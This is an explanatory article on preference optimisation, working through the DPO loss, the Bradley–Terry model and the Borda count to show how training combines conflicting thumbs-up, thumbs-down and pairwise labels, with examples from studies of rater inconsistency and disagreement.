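# Conflicting user feedback in preference optimisation: how training combines positive and negative signals

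## How feedback becomes a training signal

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers apply it late in training, once the model can write fluent text and answer questions, to change which of many possible answers it tends to give, such as shorter or warmer ones. Usually, a person either compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, or gives a single response a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A formula called a loss then converts each judgement into a small change in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. People disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier judgements, so some of these changes point in opposite directions.

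### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

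$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The policy, $\pi$, is the usual name for the model being trained. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. With hundreds of tokens the product becomes very small, so in practice people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A long answer nearly always has a lower probability than a short one because its product has more factors. The methods below measure how far training has moved each probability from its starting value, which is more informative than the probability itself.

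Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the three traditional stages of training in *KTO*. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this task on data closer to the intended use, often instructions with suitable answers. The third stage fine-tunes the model on feedback. Both kinds of fine-tuning change the model's parameters, which changes the probabilities of its responses.

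Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how much this matters by comparing how two models continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A pretrained Llama model with 405 billion parameters completes the sentence, then adds loosely related facts and stray web-page text. Tülu 3, a model of the same size that has gone through the later stages of training, names George W. Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Lambert attributes the question-and-answer format mainly to supervised fine-tuning and the manner of the answer to preference training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a text token by token, whereas preference training works on whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid.

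### Preference pairs and binary feedback

Lambert also gives two answers to the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" The short answer, *a*, is a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding late caffeine and making the bedroom dark and quiet. The detailed answer, *b*, has headings, numbered steps for tonight, a set of daily habits and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. Neither is wrong. Some users will like *a* because they can read it in five seconds, and others will want *b* because they find *a* lacking in detail.

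A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the preferred one. It is usually written $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one. Developers often collect more detail than this. In some of Anthropic's early work, labellers marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers still reduced the mark to a winner and a loser for training. ChatGPT has shown some of its users two answers side by side, and Lambert reproduces an example where the answers are so similar in content that the choice between them must be noisy. Many labels now come from models instead of people. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for this kind of training contain a strong model's judgements of other models' outputs.

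A label on a pair of answers is relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other one shown, and both answers may be good or both bad.

Binary feedback is a label of approval or disapproval on one response. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such data is cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than pairs, and their method, KTO, learns from it with separate terms for approved and disapproved responses. However, users may rate very few responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a Google assistant for programmers, for nine weeks. Every response had thumbs buttons, but users pressed them on only about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%). A product with very many users can still collect plenty of feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses thumbs data from Anthropic's assistant Claude, with 42,857 samples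 for each of October and November 2024, of which 75.7% and 73.4% respectively were positive. Those percentages do not measure general user satisfaction, because users choose whether to press the buttons and may do so in unusual conversations.

A thumbs down on *b* also doesn't show what the user wanted instead. They may have wanted *a*, a better-written *b*, or an answer that nobody has sampled yet.

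In a mixed set of labels, let $p$ be the share of comparisons in which a person picks *a* over *b*, and let $q$ be the share of approvals among the labels on one response. If 70 of 100 people pick *a* over *b*, $p$ is 0.7. If 60 of 100 give *b* a thumbs up, $q$ for *b* is 0.6. Both can be true because a person may approve of *b* and still prefer *a*.

### From comparisons to an implicit reward

To train on pairs, one needs a rule that links a numerical score to the chance of winning a comparison. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams and chess players. It gives each response a hidden score, the reward $r$. *Users as Annotators* (2025), a paper on learning from users' own side-by-side comparisons, states the model in the form most useful here:

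$$P(a \succ b \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If *a* and *b* have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the reward for *a* is higher by 1, *a* has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. The reward $r$ depends only on the prompt and the response, so the formula doesn't account for who is judging.

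The older way to use this model, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons. They then search for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model usually saved just before preference training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised.

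*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train without a separate reward model. The method starts from the known result that the policy that maximises this objective has an explicit formula.

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the total is 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

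$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for *a* and *b*, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. It cancels. What remains is the implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

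where $\theta$ stands for the parameters under training. The implicit reward is zero for a response whose probability has not changed, positive for one that has become likelier and negative for one that has become less likely.

### The DPO loss

Putting the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry model, and asking for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, yields the DPO loss:

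$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta\big(x^{(i)},y_w^{(i)}\big)-\hat r_\theta\big(x^{(i)},y_l^{(i)}\big)\Big)$$

The loss is an average over the $N$ labelled pairs, indexed by $i$. The expression inside the sigmoid is the implicit reward of the winner minus that of the loser. For the sleep question, we define the margin $m$ as the implicit reward of *a* minus that of *b*, whichever of the two wins. A label that marks *a* as the winner contributes a loss of $-\log\sigma(m)$, and one that marks *b* as the winner contributes $-\log\sigma(-m)$.

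Suppose, for illustration, that the reference model gives *a* a log-probability of −20 and the much longer *b* one of −300, and that the policy now gives them −18 and −301. The changes are +2 and −1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so $m$ is 0.3, and the large gap due to length cancels out. The loss is 0.55 for a label preferring *a* and 0.85 for a label preferring *b*. Before training starts, the policy and reference model are identical, so $m$ is zero and the loss is 0.69 for either label.

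In their summarisation test, Rafailov and colleagues reported that GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Lambert reads later comparisons as putting reinforcement learning slightly ahead, but many developers have kept DPO because it is simple and needs little compute. DPO is also useful for studying opposite labels, because the effect of a single label can be worked out in one line of calculus.

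### What one label does, and what the opposite label does

Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. By the chain rule, the gradient for one label is the slope of the loss with respect to $m$, times the gradient of $m$ with respect to the parameters. The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model's terms in $m$ are constants, because the copy is frozen, and they vanish. For a label that prefers *a*, the result is

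$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{a\succ b}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(b\mid x)\big]$$

The step against this gradient adds a push that raises the probability of *a*, the positive signal, to a push that lowers the probability of *b*, the negative signal. Now swap the label. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(-m)$, its slope becomes $+\sigma(m)$, and

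$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{b\succ a}=+\,\beta\,\sigma(m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(b\mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the same for both labels, but the sign in front of it is reversed, so the two labels move the parameters in opposite directions along the same line.

The two steps can differ in length. Each is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$ or $\sigma(m)$, and the weight is larger when the current implicit rewards rank the pair against the label. At a margin of 0.3, a label for *a* has weight 0.43 and a label for *b* has weight 0.57. At a margin of zero, both weights are 0.5 and the steps are exact opposites. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight and found that it could make the model's output degenerate.

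The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of *a* and *b*, so it falls whenever *a* gains probability relative to *b*, even if both become less likely. Lambert describes this drop in both probabilities as common in practice. A training step can also change answers to other prompts, because the same parameters produce them all. For example, a step towards the short answer about sleep can also shorten answers about cooking.

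### What the reference model and β control

The implicit reward measures change relative to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use the model from the supervised stage as the reference when they have it. Otherwise, they make one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a policy can settle on outputs that score highly but are neither useful nor varied.

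When $\beta$ is small, even a modest difference in reward can move the policy far from the reference model. If *a*'s reward is 1 higher than *b*'s, the formula for the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of *a* against *b* by $e^{1/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in an experiment on film reviews. At 5 the factor is 1.2, so the odds barely change. At 1 it is 2.7, and at 0.1 it is about 22,000.

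During training, once the margin reaches 3 in the label's favour, a further label of that kind has a weight below 0.05, and the model learns almost nothing from it. To reach that margin, the log-probability of *a* must gain 3 on that of *b* when $\beta$ is 1, and 30 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Lambert adds that the best value of $\beta$ depends on the model and the data.

### Conflicting feedback

Feedback conflicts when labels push the policy in opposite directions on the same pair, the same response or the same kind of behaviour. One label for *a* over *b* and another for *b* over *a* conflict on the pair. A thumbs up and a thumbs down for *b* conflict on the response. Labels on different pairs can also conflict on a behaviour such as answer length, for example when one label is for a short answer about sleep over a long one and another is for a long answer about cooking over a short one.

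Labels can conflict in this sense even when the person giving them is consistent, because the definition concerns how the labels push a response. Someone can like *b* enough to give it a thumbs up and still pick *a* when shown both. The thumbs up pushes *b* up, while the choice of *a* pushes it down.

A single person can produce opposite labels over time. Someone who asks about sleep at one in the morning, with work at eight, may pick *a*, but may pick *b* on a free Sunday. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) start from a similar case, a user who wants a concise recommendation for an urgent decision but a detailed explanation of an unfamiliar topic. They observe that shortening an answer can improve one response and make another less useful.

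Groups of users can also differ in what they usually want. If one group nearly always picks *a* and another nearly always picks *b*, the pooled labels are inconsistent even though each group is consistent. Shen and colleagues chose concise versus thorough as one of the two contrasts in their single-turn experiments because it recurred in survey answers from users in PRISM, a dataset of requests to language models. *PRISM-X* (2026) sorts what people say they want from an AI system into clusters, and conciseness appears in two of them, one on reasoning style and tone and the other on formality and writing style.

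The third source is the criterion. One labeller, at one moment, can judge *a* better for brevity and *b* better for completeness. Other clusters in *PRISM-X* cover citations and multiple viewpoints, and an answer that supplies either will usually be longer. Rafailov and colleagues encountered this problem when they used GPT-4 to judge summaries. When asked only which summary covered the important points better, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary to PPO's in 47% of comparisons. When the question also mentioned conciseness, it preferred DPO's in 54%, which reversed the overall winner and was closer to the human judges' 58%.

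A dataset of plain preference pairs stores two conflicting labels as $(x, a, b)$ and $(x, b, a)$, with no field for who judged, when, or by what standard. The records are therefore the same whether the labels came from one tired person, two groups or two criteria.

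## Where opposite labels come from

Suppose ten people rate the detailed sleep answer, *b*, and six approve while four disapprove. The share of approvals, $q$, is 0.6. At least four situations can produce this count, and a good training method would treat each differently.

Some labels may be mistakes, because people press the wrong button, skim, or fail to notice that an answer is false. A training method should discard such labels, but the smaller group isn't always the one that made them. If *b* contains a false claim about sleeping tablets that only four readers spotted, the six approvals are the mistakes, and a majority vote would keep them.

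The ten people may instead have no settled opinion of *b*. Each might approve of it six times in ten, depending on whether they first notice its useful steps or its length. A single label is then weak evidence of what the same person will want tomorrow, so training should give it less weight.

Opposite labels can also come from people whose preferences consistently differ. Suppose six out of ten people like long answers, four don't, and all ten would give the same labels next week. Both kinds of label are then correct, and a compromise answer may suit neither group. The training method should keep the labels separate, by person or by group.

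The labels may also conflict because nobody recorded a circumstance that mattered. All ten might approve of *b* only when they have time to read it, and only six had time. Adding the circumstance to the prompt removes the conflict, because the labels then belong to two different prompts.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question is a simple way to check whether a preference is settled. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated an answer "much better" and 58.6%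 when they had rated it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which the scale also offered, rather than to the other answer. The researchers used only the "much better" comparisons for their reward model.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Most preference datasets don't deliberately ask a rater the same question twice, so to look for similar inconsistency in feedback on language models, they searched for accidental repeats in two datasets that identify the rater.

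*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Up to four models answer a participant's first message, and the participant scores each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stores the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but doesn't show the participant the number. The highest-scoring model then continues the conversation and supplies two answers at each turn. An ID links every score to a profile of the participant.

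The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts are borderline by design. Participants rated the prompts alone, without responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues converted each prompt into a vector and compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. To match items, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rates an identical prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's scores for the two items differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the score shifts within an annotator. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms 240 of 673 (35.7%). The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

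The 56.4% figure is doubtful. A robustness check in the same paper lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent, and the median seems to come from this larger pool. The pool probably includes pairs of different answers to the same prompt, since four answers to an opening message make six pairs with a prompt similarity of 1. Rating a good answer 80 and a poor one 30 isn't inconsistent. Even among the 136 flagged pairs, only 65 had identical responses.

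For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, 35 on average. They coded each case by hand for features including the type of content, the quality of the response and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it.

Of the 44 cases, 25 (57%) were classed as non-attitudes, ratings with no preference behind them. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 (32%) were classed as constructed preferences, which people form while rating, from whatever considerations come to mind. One person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, perhaps because it looked balanced at one moment and evasive at another. Four cases (9%) were classed as measurement artefacts. In one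 of these, a person scored a response that merely repeated the prompt at both 47 and 1. The remaining case was classed as a genuine but unsettled view about an AI agreeing with a political statement.

They advise excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes, fixing the task or screening annotators where artefacts appear, and interpreting constructed preferences with caution. They accept the objection that constructed preferences are not always noise, because a person who picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a measurable weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable.

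The percentages cover only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't estimate how common non-attitudes are. The researchers also used the type of content when classifying, which partly explains their finding that all 18 generic exchanges were non-attitudes. Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time, because PRISM shows two samples from one model at each later turn and the samples can be identical. Several of the published examples are remarks from the middle of a conversation, where this could have happened. If a participant gave different scores to identical texts shown side by side, the difference would reflect imprecise use of the slider more than a change of opinion.

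The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs equivalent in meaning, and counted a person's ratings of these as strongly inconsistent if they differed by more than 30 points. In the other four pairs, one prompt should be more harmful, and they counted ratings as strongly inconsistent if the person rated the other prompt more harmful by over 15 points. By this test, 78 observations (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems. But participants' average ratings for those two prompts also differed by 15 points, so they may have seen a difference that the researcher who judged the pair equivalent did not.

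### How inconsistent raters change the totals

To study the effect on aggregation, Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how consistently each person rated prompts within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variance of the person's ratings in that theme by the variance expected from random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the ratings within a theme vary as much as a random selection would. The half of the annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Across annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the mean harm rating was −0.65.

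They then drew five annotators at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. According to the paper, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, 17 prompts flip when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half votes. Of the 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3% and the two counts together are 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine both comparisons.

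The ratio also has a weakness as a measure of reliability. Li and colleagues chose prompts ranging from benign to harmful, so one theme can hold both mild and severe requests. A careful rater who separates them will have a higher variance within the theme than one who reacts only to the topic. Filtering on the ratio could therefore remove careful raters along with careless ones. If the more permissive raters hold a stable view, filtering would also remove a real difference between people as if it were noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting improves a reward model. They found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't use these traits to screen for it when they recruit raters.

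### Disagreement between people

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four judgements each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The paper counted a pair as diverging when annotators preferred different responses, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator considered the first response significantly better and at least one considered the second significantly better.

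*Whose Gold?* (2026) reports a higher disagreement rate for MultiPref, where two of the four annotators on each pair are screened experts. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so screening for expertise evidently doesn't produce agreement. The rate appears to treat a tie as a third verdict, which means an expert who sees no difference is counted as disagreeing with one who sees a slight difference.

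Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the divided pairs and noted why the annotators might have disagreed. The table lists the most common causes, and a pair can have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
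| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

The most common cause is the one in the sleep example. Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotators' errors. But they studied only the texts and did not question the annotators. The difference in length shows what people disagreed about, but it can't show whether they would take the same sides next week. The disagreements attributed to taste could include people with fixed opposite tastes, people who waver, and people who happened to be in a hurry.

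Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even when they asked about the same topic. They gathered near-identical prompts from different participants, including "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven irreligious people. In their US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among the models shown. PRISM is of little use for studying whether people prefer short or long answers, because the researchers told the models to stay within 50 words so that length wouldn't sway the scores.

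Missing context accounts for some of the disagreement. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) cites agreement rates as low as about 65% on two-way choices, and argues that added context could reverse many, perhaps most, of these judgements. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) gave evaluators follow-up questions and answers that supplied details missing from vague queries. Agreement rose significantly among model judges, but only sometimes among people. Either the added details were often not the ones that mattered to the human judges, or much of their disagreement had another source.

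### Telling the causes apart

The six approvals and four disapprovals are consistent with all four causes, and a list of the ten labels without names adds no information to the total. Recording names and having the same ten people label *b* again is enough to distinguish fixed disagreement between people from variation in each person's verdict. If six people always approve and four never do, all ten will repeat their verdicts. If each person instead approves with probability 0.6 each time, the chance that their two verdicts match is $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, so about five of the ten will repeat theirs.

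The rate at which labels match doesn't distinguish random errors from changes in people's circumstances. If all ten people like *b* but a faulty button flips four labels in ten at random, two labels will match 52% of the time. The rate is also 52% if the button works but people approve only when they have time, which is on six occasions in ten. In the second case, recording whether each person was in a hurry would make it possible to compare only labels given under the same condition, and 100% of those would match.

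Telling a labelling mistake from an unsettled view requires yet another kind of evidence. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, explain their labels, and later check whether they still stand by them. According to the paper, the field lacks both a theory and workable procedures for distinguishing errors from valid variation.

Opposite labels can also come from annotators who interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each will label consistently, so their disagreement looks like a stable difference in taste, although clearer instructions might remove it.

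User identifiers help even without repeats, provided that each person labels many items. If the four people who disapproved of *b* also disapprove of long answers about cooking, they more likely share a preference for short answers than all made labelling mistakes. Inferring such groups from comparisons without identifiers is harder. Profiles are a poor substitute for a person's own history of labels. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits.

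Planned repeats add little to the cost of labelling. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 extra labels add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Developers must also keep each annotator's individual answers. HelpSteer2 originally provided only mean scores, but a later update added the individual annotations, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues for releasing each annotator's preferences. PRISM identifies its raters, but no two of them rate the same item, as *Whose Gold?* observes. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate every item, but there are no exact repeats.

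## What a pairwise loss does with opposite labels

If a dataset has many labels preferring *a* over *b* and many preferring *b* over *a*, the two groups push the margin between *a* and *b* in opposite directions, and these pushes balance at some value. For DPO, the share of labels on each side determines that value.

### One pair with a share *p* of labels for *a*

Suppose a share $p$ of the labels prefer *a* and the remaining $1-p$ prefer *b*. The average DPO loss is then

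$$\mathcal{L}(m)=-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slopes of the two terms are $-p\,\sigma(-m)$ and $(1-p)\,\sigma(m)$. Since $\sigma(-m)=1-\sigma(m)$, they add up to

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm}=\sigma(m)-p$$

Here $\sigma(m)$ is the share of comparisons that the Bradley–Terry model predicts *a* will win, and $p$ is the share that *a* actually won. While the prediction is below $p$, a larger margin lowers the loss. Once the prediction is above $p$, a larger margin raises it. The minimum is where the two are equal:

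$$m^*=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When $p$ is 0.6, $m^*$ is 0.41. At that margin, each label for *a* has weight 0.4 and each label for *b* has weight 0.6. Out of 100 labels, the 60 for *a* have a total weight of 24, and so do the 40 for *b*. The minority's labels gain weight as the policy moves away from them, and the policy stops moving when the two totals are equal.

If the labels split evenly, $m^*$ is zero and the policy keeps the reference model's odds of *a* against *b*, whether two groups hold firm opposite views or everyone picked at random. If all the labels agree, no finite margin minimises the loss, so the margin keeps growing, ever more slowly, as long as training continues.

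Writing out the implicit rewards in $m^*$ gives the odds of the trained policy:

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi(b\mid x)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}$$

The table shows how much training multiplies the reference model's odds of *a* against *b*.

| Share *p* preferring *a* | Best margin | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
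| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 2.3 | about 4,800 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 9 | about 3.5 billion |

Suppose the reference model writes only *a* and *b*, equally often. After training on labels split 60 to 40 in favour of *a*, a policy with $\beta$ at 1 writes *a* 60% of the time, matching the split. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it writes *a* 98% of the time, even though 40% of people preferred *b*.

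The reference model can also outweigh the labels. If it makes *b* 100 times as likely as *a*, a 58-fold rise in the odds of *a* still leaves *a* only 0.58 times as likely as *b*, although most people prefer *a*. To become more likely than *b*, *a* would need more than 61% of the labels with $\beta$ at 0.1, and more than 99% with $\beta$ at 1.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove the general condition in their paper on KTO. For $p$ above 0.5, the best DPO policy gives the minority's response *b* the higher probability whenever

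$$p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)<(1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)$$

They describe this as a worst case, with a slim majority and a poorly aligned reference model. The implicit reward still ranks *a* above *b*, because it measures how far each response's probability has moved from its value under the reference model. KTO's update, by contrast, raises the probability of the majority's response relative to the other if it weights approval and disapproval equally.

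Whole responses of different lengths easily meet the condition. In the earlier example, the reference model gave the short sleep answer a log-probability of −20 and the detailed one −300. If 60% of people prefer the detailed answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, training raises its log-odds over the short one from −280 to about −276, so that exact text remains extremely unlikely. This may be harmless, because there are far more ways to word a detailed answer than a one-sentence answer, and users care whether the model writes any good detailed answer. The theorem treats *a* and *b* as the only possible outputs, so it fits best where a prompt has only a few plausible short answers.

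### Several responses and the Borda count

Most datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, but training still combines labels from different pairs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that when members of a population have different rewards, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, a score named after a voting rule.

To find the Borda count of a response $y$, draw a rival $y'$ from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that supplied the responses in the dataset, and ask a random annotator to compare the two. The count is the probability that the annotator prefers $y$:

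$$\mathrm{NBC}(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

With one pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted share of wins equals the observed share. With several responses and a mixed population, one score per response usually can't match the observed share for every pair. Training can only match each response's average over all its rivals:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)\big]=\mathrm{NBC}(y\mid x)$$

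The left side rises with $\hat r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher implicit reward. The equation assumes unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to reach the minimum, so real training only approximates it. A response with a higher implicit reward can also remain less likely than another if the reference model favoured the other strongly enough.

Because the Borda count depends on the rivals, adding a third option can change the order of the other two. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, two types of user are equally common and each follows the Bradley–Terry model. Applied to the sleep question, with *c* as a third answer, their rewards are:

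| Response | Users who like short answers | Users who like detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| *b* | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| *c* | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In a direct comparison, *b* beats *a* 50.2% of the time. But *a* beats *c* 57% of the time and *b* beats *c* only 52%, so comparisons with *c* raise *a*'s Borda count more than *b*'s. If *c* makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two share the rest equally, *b* has the higher Borda count, but at 4% *a* does. Nobody's preferences have changed, and collecting more labels wouldn't restore the original order.

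In this example the two counts differ by 0.001 or less, so the probabilities would barely change. The effect is larger in a second version, where the third response has a reward of 2 for both types, making it nobody's favourite, and all three responses appear equally often. The Borda count is then about 0.62 for *a* and 0.55 for *b*, although *b* leads when the third response is absent.

In another of their examples, a third of users strongly like long summaries, a third strongly like short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Short and long summaries have the same average reward, 1.33, and medium ones have 1, but medium summaries have the highest Borda count. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. The lead is small, about 0.502 to 0.499, so the main problem here is that DPO hardly changes the policy. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO would raise the odds of a medium summary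 against a long one by only 14%, while training on the average reward would reduce them 28-fold.

To see how often sampling matters outside constructed examples, the same researchers took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, treated the answer options as responses, and estimated each group's reward for each option. Changing how often the options were sampled altered the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136. In half the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. The surveys didn't ask for pairwise comparisons, so these rankings depend on the model used to estimate the rewards.

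### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already proved a similar result for reward models. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not in the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion, an unrecorded circumstance or a momentary error. A single reward model fitted to comparisons with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda counts, whichever of these causes produced the opposite labels.

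The causes differ in how much harm they do. If hidden context adds independent, identically distributed noise to each response's value, the Borda order normally matches the order of average value. Momentary wavering that affects all responses alike roughly meets this condition, but a stable taste for short answers doesn't, because it raises the value of some responses and lowers the value of others.

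Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students may not learn how to afford college. A comparison records which response someone preferred but not how much it mattered to them.

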